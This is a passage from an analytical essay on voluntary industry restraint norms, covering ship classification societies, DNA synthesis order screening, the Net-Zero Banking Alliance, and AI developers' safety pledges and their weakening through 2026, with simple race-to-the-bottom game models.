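Tor Svensen, an executive at one of the largest societies, did not welcome the expansion. He told Seatrade Maritime that membership was "no longer a guarantee of quality as it was before". He had a commercial reason to think so, since a large society with a strong name gains when customers stop treating all members as equal. But he had a point, because although admitting more firms covers more ships, it makes membership a weaker sign of quality unless the entry standard is high.

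IACS has also continued to dominate the market after losing a member. It removed the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and IMarEST (2024), the marine engineers' institute, still put its members' share at more than 90 percent of merchant tonnage. The Russian register was not one of the largest members, though, and losing Lloyd's Register would probably hurt the association far more.

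Shipping has become safer since the early 1990s, and the association's audits may have helped. But many other measures were introduced around the same time, which makes the audits' effect hard to isolate. European governments inspected more foreign ships in their ports, for example, and the EU sped up the removal of single-hulled tankers like the *Erika* and *Prestige* from its waters.

### The 2009 dispute over screening DNA orders

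Companies that make synthetic DNA sell it online to scientists, mostly for research on diseases and vaccines. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies check the order and the customer, and refuse orders they cannot explain. The restraint norm is to pay for these checks and accept the lost sales.

Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes how the norm of screening DNA orders began. Blue Heron Biotechnology, an early adopter, had flagged many orders, nearly all from people working on vaccines or basic biology, and had never found a customer with malicious intent. The company could see the cost of screening every week but had no way to count any attacks it prevented.

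Seven American and European DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 to standardise their checks. It depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies started another in 2007, the International Association Synthetic Biology, whose members agreed that they should not compete over security.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers began to compete over screening. Most companies used software to compare each order with known pathogens, then had an expert judge any match. DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany proposed to drop the expert and rely on an automated check against a list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper, since experts spend most of their time clearing harmless orders, but it would have missed threats not yet on the list.

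Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped write the German group's code, feared that the cheaper standard would spread. A company that persists with a lower standard "can drag the industry down", he said in an article in Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*. This is much the same problem the machine makers had, except that DNA2.0 and GENEART openly proposed that everyone run a cheaper test instead of secretly skipping the test themselves.

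Other companies resisted the proposal, and its supporters had backed off by September. In November the German group finished its code, which required an expert to assess flagged orders. Few other companies signed quickly. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that GENEART and Blue Heron were still considering it, though both thought their current practice differed little from the code's requirements. Both later declined to sign because the code left technical details to an expert group that would not be accountable to the companies.

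Two weeks after the German group's meeting, GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced a rival body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five companies had written its protocol in private, and smaller firms worried that they would have no say in later changes. But the protocol also required a human expert to review suspicious orders, and Tucker found it remarkably similar to the German code.

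Human review survived even though the two biggest suppliers had wanted to drop it, most likely because most companies already did it and would have had to justify a visible drop in standards. Some large customers also cared about screening. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, required it of its DNA suppliers.

An official standard can weaken a voluntary one if it gives firms a respectable reason to do less. The US government nearly revived the cheaper approach by accident in November 2009, when its draft guidance recommended an automated comparison that would have missed dangerous organisms outside an official list. At a workshop the following January, one participant warned that companies that preferred fast and cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that the rest would have to follow to stay competitive.

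### Why screening became harder to afford

Tucker thought a company would not profit from skipping screening, because screening was cheap compared with the other costs of making DNA and the black market was too small to support a company that catered to it. In the machine makers' terms, a firm that stopped screening while the others kept screening would earn less than the 10 it earned before, so it would continue however little it cared about the future.

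By 2026 at least one supplier saw it very differently. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argued that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, while a provider that skips it may win the order. He runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA and screens its customers, so he would gain from a law that forced his rivals to pay for screening too. His complaint is still believable, because it would be odd for a company to invite regulation of something that cost it nothing.

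Falling prices probably explain part of the disagreement. If checking an average order costs $5, that is 1 percent of a $500 order but 10 percent of a $50 one. DNA has become much cheaper since 2010, and unless the cost of screening fell as quickly, it now takes up a bigger share of each sale. Tucker himself said intense price competition was already driving less efficient companies out of business.

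His argument also overlooked ordinary customers. A company that skips screening can profit without selling to terrorists, because it can attract honest researchers who dislike paperwork and want their DNA quickly.

Tucker expected a few large suppliers to dominate the industry, which would let big buyers insist on screening. There was consolidation, and the norm survived it reasonably well. Life Technologies bought GENEART in 2010 and Danaher bought Integrated DNA Technologies in 2018, and both acquired companies stayed in the consortium. New suppliers also appeared. Some joined, including Twist Bioscience, a Californian company founded in 2013, but others had no obligation to.

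### What 80 percent coverage means

The consortium's five founders announced that they represented about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity (ATUM, formerly DNA2.0, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). The figure came from the companies themselves, and people have repeated it for years while suppliers entered and left the market.

The consortium revised its protocol in 2017, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes, but the revision doesn't show that members follow it. JCVI, a genomics research institute, judged after five years of official US guidance that a large majority of the industry was complying voluntarily. A company must show that it can screen before it joins the consortium, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) pointed out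 that it is not tested again. A member's screening could therefore decline for years without any other member finding out. The US nuclear industry, by contrast, inspects its plants repeatedly.

High coverage also protects the public less in DNA synthesis than in most of the earlier cases. A town's air gets much cleaner if 80 percent of its factories cut their smoke by half, but a customer whose dangerous order is refused by 80 percent of DNA suppliers can try the rest. Tucker concluded that even one company outside the norm reduces security everywhere. The firms that follow the norm therefore bear its full cost, while the public gets only part of the benefit until the last few firms join.

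For this reason, the share of companies that screen may matter more than their share of the market. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These goals suggest that the industry is not yet close to either level.

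### From guidance to conditions on funding

The US government finalized its voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In April 2024 it told scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. The government was using its power as a customer, much as state governments had when they stopped buying Ford's cars.

An executive order of May 2025 then directed federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that policy changes between administrations could undermine the commercial incentive to screen. A supplier will hesitate to buy a better screening system if the next president may drop the requirement.

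The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter scheme, which takes full effect in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified.
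- The institute will send test orders to see whether the screening works.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The test orders address the weakness in the consortium's entry check. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Tucker had warned that if such machines became widespread, scientists would rely less on commercial suppliers and screening would protect the public less. That shift would be serious for the screening norm because only suppliers had agreed to it.

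The policy still leaves out privately funded buyers. A supplier that made 60 percent of its sales to laboratories with federal grants would risk most of its business by giving up certification. An uncertified competitor that sold only to private customers would have no such sales to lose, and could undercut the first supplier on price when they competed for a private customer. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the policy's preamble acknowledges this kind of competition.

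Many of the companies want Congress to require screening. In June 2026 American DNA makers signed an open letter asking for a mandate. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too. A Senate bill from January would require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A related House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee. In November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill in its next session.

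Britain and the European Union have moved in the same direction. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 but left it voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require suppliers in the EU to screen, if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the US market. That is plausible for companies that export to America, but suppliers that sell only at home would not have this reason to screen.

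### What the banks promised

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. A bank that joined promised to cut the emissions it financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any emissions that remained. It had eighteen months to set targets for 2030 or sooner and to name the industries it would tackle first. Deutsche Bank, for example, chose oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel.

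The pledge was a restraint norm because a bank that turns down a profitable loan to an oil company may lose the business to a rival. The alliance could do little to enforce it. Members reported their own progress, and the alliance could remove a bank that failed to report. It was unclear what would happen to one that reported honestly but missed its target.

Even so, more than 138 banks with over 40 percent of the world's banking assets had joined by the time Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez studied them in *Business as Usual* (2024). The banks that joined tended to be large, and they lent more than other banks to polluting industries such as mining. Dirtier chemical companies were also more likely to join Responsible Care. But a bank with many polluting borrowers also has the most emissions to cut, so its joining could have been good news if it had then cut them.

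### Whether members lent differently

Sastry and colleagues used confidential European Central Bank records of nearly every loan above €25,000 to companies in the euro area. They compared members with other banks, targeted industries with other industries, and the years before joining with the years after. A fall in members' lending to polluters after joining would not by itself show that membership was the cause, because high interest rates or a weak economy might have reduced everyone's lending.

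Suppose members' lending to the industries they targeted falls by 6 percent and their other lending falls by 1 percent, while other banks' lending to the same industries falls by 5 percent and their other lending doesn't change. The gap is 5 points in both groups, so on those numbers the pledge had no effect, even though members' lending looks like restraint when viewed alone.

The researchers found that members did not reduce lending to the industries they had targeted any more than banks outside the alliance did. With 95 percent confidence, the results rule out a reduction of more than 2.6 percent because of the pledge, which would be €260 million for a member with €10 billion of such loans. Interest rates for polluting borrowers did not change either, and members did not increase their financing of renewable power projects any faster than other banks.

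In an earlier version of their study, Sastry and colleagues found that lenders reduced credit to the industries they had marked as priorities, but that banks with climate commitments reduced it no more than other banks did. A member could therefore have published a truthful chart of falling loans to polluters without having given anything up.

Sastry and colleagues also tested banks' frequent claim that they would rather help polluters change than abandon them. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set a formal climate target after their bank joined, and their emissions, as verified under the EU's carbon trading system, did not fall significantly.

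Joining substantially improved the banks' ratings for environmental and social responsibility from MSCI, a company that scores firms for investors. Verner told MIT Sloan, his business school, that there had been "more talk than action".

The study covers only banks based in the euro area, and it came out in April 2024, just three years after the alliance began. Members were aiming at 2030, and some may have planned their hardest cuts for later. Banks outside the alliance may also have changed their lending because of the same public pressure, which would hide part of the effect. But the finding is hard to dismiss, because the study uses the banks' own choice of priority industries and measures actual loans.

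### Why the American banks left

Goldman Sachs resigned from the alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January 2025, the rest of the six largest American banks had also left: Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase. Canadian banks left next, and then several in Japan.

Banks, politicians and journalists have blamed banks' retreat from their climate pledges on antitrust threats, politics and the profits from lending to energy companies. All three factors were present, but they did not change at the same time.

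Energy profits are the least convincing explanation for the American banks' departure. Oil and gas companies made exceptional profits in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the banks stayed in the alliance then and left when oil was cheaper. Membership had not stopped European banks from lending to polluting industries, so there is little reason to think that the Americans left to win back loans they had been refusing. They may have worried about future costs, since the 2030 targets were getting closer and would eventually require real cuts. In early 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its own target of net-zero lending, which suggests that it had wanted more than to leave the alliance quietly.

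The antitrust threat was more serious. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law. Rivals who jointly refuse to finance a lawful industry are on weak legal ground, for the same reasons the engineers lost their case in 1978. The alliance had a reasonable defense, because each bank set its own targets and made its own loans. But a bank making that defense in court could still have faced years of legal fees and demands for its internal emails.

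But American banks were already worried about antitrust law in September 2022, when they threatened to leave because a UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges wanted strict limits on coal, oil and gas. The following month, the wider financial coalition to which the alliance belonged stopped requiring members to take part in that campaign. The banks stayed once they had won these looser terms, which suggests that fear of antitrust law was not enough by itself to make them leave.

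Political pressure fits the timing of the banks' departures best. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) traces them to the months after Trump's victory on a promise of more oil and gas drilling. Republican states had already made membership expensive. A 2021 Texas law restricted state business with firms that boycott energy companies, and the state's attorney general reviewed whether alliance members could keep underwriting municipal bonds there. After the election, the banks could expect similar hostility from the federal government.

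The political and legal causes overlap, because an unfriendly administration is also more likely to bring an antitrust case. In November 2024, the month of the US presidential election, Texas and other states sued three large asset managers over their coal holdings and climate commitments, which made the legal risk look more real. Banks had already faced the legal argument for two years, and they probably began to take it seriously because of the political change.

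Government officials punished banks for keeping their climate pledges, whereas outside enforcement usually supports a norm by punishing firms that break it. Resigning helped a bank by sparing it this punishment, not by letting it make more loans, so the bank had no reason to wait and see whether its rivals would keep restricting theirs.

### The banks that stayed

The alliance had required members to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax this requirement, arguing that a wider range of paths was compatible with the Paris Agreement on climate change, as Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reported.

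The American banks did not return under the looser terms, which is further evidence that they had left for reasons other than overly demanding targets. Large European banks also left despite the looser terms, HSBC in July 2025 and Barclays and UBS in August.

Lenox's account of the chemical association helps explain why exits continued. In the earlier example, a company with a tenth of the industry stayed because membership cost it 2 and leaving would have cost it 30. If the largest members have already left and the program is worth 150 to the industry instead of 1,000, leaving would cost the same company only 4.5. If political attention has meanwhile raised the cost of membership to 5, the company leaves too, even if its managers' views on the climate haven't changed.

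On 27 August the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and turning the guidance into a framework that any bank could use, according to UNEP FI (2025). The alliance suspended its activities during the vote and closed on 3 October. ESG Dive (2025) noted that it was the second UN-aligned climate group in finance to stop that year. The equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its work shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, resigned in January.

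Banks that had stayed in the alliance could keep their own targets, and the guidance on setting them remained available to everyone. But the banks no longer had a common deadline, and the end of membership also ended the alliance's only penalty, removal for failing to report. Members had also voted to spend another six to twelve months discussing how to continue the work.

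## AI developers' safety pledges and how they were kept, 2019 to July 2026

Most of the joint safety pledges that AI developers made from 2023 onwards had no penalty for breaking them, whereas the bank alliance could at least remove a member that failed to report. Many also concerned models that nobody had built yet, so a company could sign without giving up any sales that year. The pledges that matter most came from *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

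### How much trust a careful developer needs

In 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project that took safety seriously came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2019, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, cited this promise as a step towards avoiding a harmful race.

Askell and colleagues worried that a company could get ahead by cutting its safety work, and that its rivals would then cut theirs to catch up. The temptation is strongest when the leading companies are close together. Drug companies race one another too, but regulators, courts and customers keep their safety work above a minimum. Askell and colleagues thought these checks were weaker in AI. Buyers could not inspect a complex model for hidden dangers, much of the harm might fall on people who had never bought it, and few laws dealt with AI specifically.

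Their paper works out when a company would be careful anyway, using a single choice between two rivals. A company develops its system carefully if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The company earns a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless.

For the machine makers, these values are 10, 2, 16 and 4. If they face the choice only once, each firm earns more by skipping the test whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust would lead it to test. If lawsuits over accidents cut the lone defector's profit from 16 to 9, each firm would test if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If customers also paid slightly more for a tested machine, so that a lone tester earned 3 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to one-half.

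Trust between companies can sustain restraint once liability or customers have made them less tempted to abandon it. Companies can build that trust by letting rivals see what they do. But Askell and colleagues point out that when a company stops trusting a rival, the rival has reason to distrust it too.

### A race in which promises are optional

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a race between two teams. A safe team spends resources on precautions at every step of development and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s (its *speed advantage*). The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. But an unsafe winner may lose everything it has earned in a disaster. The chance of this is the *disaster risk*, r.

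Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. Ignoring the small income they earn along the way, both teams do better by being safe if s(1 − r) < 1, or equivalently if r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play may still fail to spread. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Allowing for its speed and the risk of disaster, an unsafe team gets the equivalent of s(1 − r) prizes against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Copying favours safety only if the safe team's two results add up to more than the unsafe team's, which requires r to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). Unsafe play therefore spreads, although both teams would be better off safe, when

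1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, this range runs from about 0.33 to 0.78.

One of the paper's cases has a disaster risk of 0.6, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps. At each step the teams also share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost a safe team 1. A team's average earnings per step are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
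| Team is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

Two safe teams each earn half the prize, or 50 a step, plus 2 in income, minus a cost of 1. A lone unsafe team wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, so it earns 150 a step, plus 2.4 in income. It has a 40 percent chance of keeping any of this, which makes its average 61. Each team therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and both end up with 30.8 instead of 51.

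Above a disaster risk of roughly two-thirds, distrust of the rival is a bigger obstacle to safety than the temptation to gain by being the only unsafe team. If the risk rises to 0.7, a lone unsafe team earns only about 46, so a team would rather stay safe if it trusted its rival to do so. But a safe team loses so much when its rival is unsafe that it would need to be about 81 percent sure the rival would stay safe.

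Han and colleagues next let the teams promise, before the race starts, to act safely. The promise holds only if both make it. If a team breaks the promise, either its rival or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A rival that imposes the sanction usually loses some speed too. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

If the sanction brought the cheat level with its safe rival, the cheat would share the prize and still have a 60 percent chance of losing its share to a disaster. Its average earnings would fall from 61 to about 21, so cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

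In simulations, optional promises made unsafe play less common across much of the range where it was harmful. They worked best when a team could slow a rival that broke its promise without slowing itself much. When punishment slowed both teams equally, some cheats survived. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy was to make the promise, keep it with rivals that had also promised, punish those that cheated, and play unsafely against those that refused to promise.

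The model leaves out several things that broke earlier norms. In the model, every breach is visible by the next step, and someone can always slow the offender down. A real developer has no obvious way to slow a rival's research, though Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts or damage to the offender's reputation might work. Each team is also either always safe or always unsafe, so the model can't represent a company that gradually weakens its rules.

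In the model, a disaster harms only the reckless team. If it also harmed the public, safety would be better for society even at risks well below 0.33, where the model treats unsafe play as the better outcome. The race also has only two teams, so one team's refusal to promise affects only one rival. In a real market, one large company's refusal could give every other company a reason to stop being careful. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more teams but leave promises among larger groups to future work.

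### What the companies promised together

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to:

- test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
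- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people identify AI-made sound and images;
- publish what their models can do and where they fall short;
- research the risks to society;
- support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept them. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company behind its rivals could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

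Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum planned an advisory board, a charter and an executive board, and expected to be one of several places where companies could discuss safety and act on it together. It has since published technical reports to help members carry out their pledges.

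Sixteen companies signed a more specific pledge at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, as the banks had with their climate targets.

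Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline by a wide margin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had published a framework by June 2026. The Seoul pledge had no penalty for missing the deadline.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was also voluntary, but developers that followed it could use it to show that they were meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

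Meta refused to sign the code but still had to comply with the Act, which gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Any company that didn't sign therefore had to find another way to comply. The Seoul pledge had no such law behind it, so a company that ignored it had no legal duty to do anything else instead.

### Scores for the White House commitments

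Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77, Microsoft at 73, Amazon and Meta at 67 each, and IBM at 53. Apple was last at 13.

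The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. This is the reverse of the adverse selection that King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. Membership directly helped some companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point added only 3.3 percentage points to their scores. A better explanation is that the commitments were written with large developers in mind. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models themselves, so they have few model weights to protect.

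Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them. All 16 published what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Their average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A low score on security is hard to interpret, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The 92 percent average on identifying AI-made sound and images is inflated, because companies without models that generate them passed automatically. Among the eight that had such models, the average was 84 percent.

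These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no comparison with companies that never signed, so unlike the research on bank lending, it cannot test whether the pledge changed its members' behaviour.

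A company can keep a promise to test a model before release and still let its staff use the model before testing is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its external testing finished only after its own staff had been using a model widely. During that time, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could behave in ways nobody intended.

### Policies that a company can rewrite

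Developers make their most detailed promises in *frontier safety policies*, published documents that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under such a policy, a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon might need stronger protection against theft and misuse before anyone outside the company can use it.

These policies are similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Eleven covered the security of model weights. But Nvidia and Cohere focused on risks in particular uses of AI, while xAI and Magic relied more than most on benchmark scores.

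The Seoul pledge made having a safety framework a shared norm, but each company writes its own and can revise it without asking the others. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore change its policy and still comply with the new version. A master weaver in Wildberg who wanted to use cheaper yarn could not change the guild's rules on his own.

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

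There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan attacks, OpenAI may protect few people by keeping its own safeguards stricter. The clause could also deter a rival from releasing such a model, because OpenAI could respond by relaxing its safeguards, which would remove the rival's advantage.

OpenAI's threat to relax its rules works only if the rival values other companies' safeguards. Seagram was happy for other distillers to advertise on television, and a developer that cares little about safety may likewise not mind if OpenAI relaxes its rules. Any frontier developer can also trigger the clause, including one that never made a comparable promise. If several companies adopt similar clauses, the least careful developer could lead all of them to loosen their rules. This is the main objection from reviewers for the Future of Life Institute,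 who thought conditional commitments encouraged a race to the bottom.

The conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model avoids some of this danger because both teams know who has promised and what counts as cheating. Under OpenAI's clause, the company itself judges whether a rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, so a retreat should at least be visible.

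### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had gone further than most developers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and adopted a more flexible policy, as Semafor reported.

An Anthropic executive said it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred letting the company respond flexibly to binding it in advance with a rule. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that any one company could slow down without regulation.

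Their argument is plausible. In Han and colleagues' example, a safe team facing an unsafe rival earns 0.6, but would earn 30.8 if it were unsafe too. A developer that paused alone could lose customers and researchers while its rivals built an equally dangerous model. It would also have less influence over how the rest of the industry handled that model.

Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The promise was valuable because it seemed likely to hold even when holding back put the company at a disadvantage. Dropping it gave rivals and the public less reason to believe that similar promises would survive competition. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute went further and said that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

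Reviewers raised their grade for Anthropic's safety framework from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. They considered the framework the most detailed in the industry and credited it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Outside reviewers may well make Anthropic's decisions easier to check, but the company no longer promises to pause on its own and will only consider pausing in light of what competitors do.

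The reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind for effectively voiding the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta for weakening its own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised in the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. The promise still stood, but it meant less once the companies had loosened the policies meant to implement it.

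None of this proves that any of the four released a model its earlier policy would have blocked. A developer that weakens a rule before it applies has not broken it, but the public may end up with the same protection as if it had.

### Bans on military use

Restraint on military work weakened over roughly the same period. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing.

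The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company lost the contract after refusing to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The refusal is stronger evidence of restraint than a published policy because Anthropic gave up revenue. As with American banks' climate pledges, a government made restraint more expensive for the company practising it.

But the limits did not cover every military use that worried critics. The institute's reviewers objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system in the strike, but maintained that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

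### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its fourth safety index in July 2026. The index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A. The experts decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

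The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The table compares them with the scores in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
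| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies' scores barely changed, although the reviewers said all three had weakened pledges to pause. Those pledges were one part of the companies' safety frameworks, which were one of six areas graded. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points. The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are probably more meaningful, but they may not be entirely due to the companies' behaviour, because the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer.

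Companies received their worst grades for their plans to control future AI systems, with none scoring above D+. The reviewers also found serious weaknesses in how the leading companies enforced their own rules. OpenAI's management could override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval. Few policies defined their danger thresholds in numbers, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had crossed one.

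The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves. A company that publishes little may be more careful than its grade suggests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about weakened pledges depends less on the reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a published policy.

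Mistral, the only graded company that Axios quoted in response, said the index penalised open models, which customers can download and modify. It argued that those customers could add whatever safeguards they needed, and warned against letting a few companies decide in private what was safe for everyone. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* included a similar complaint from Mistral that the index did not suit its approach.

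Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, since a developer has less control over a model once customers have their own copies. But customers can remove safeguards as well as add them, and a company that releases open models can still publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI, which had taken part in earlier years.

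By the time the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that each offer depended on rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

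## The attempt at joint restraint among AI developers, July to December 2026

When the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, the leading developers would consider slowing down only if their rivals did too. Over the next five months, they tried to find terms they could all accept. They planned a self-regulatory body and signed a one-page accord at the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work.

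The US government had recently shown that it could restrain a developer directly. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such pressure can stop one release, but companies learn little from it about how to avoid the next intervention.

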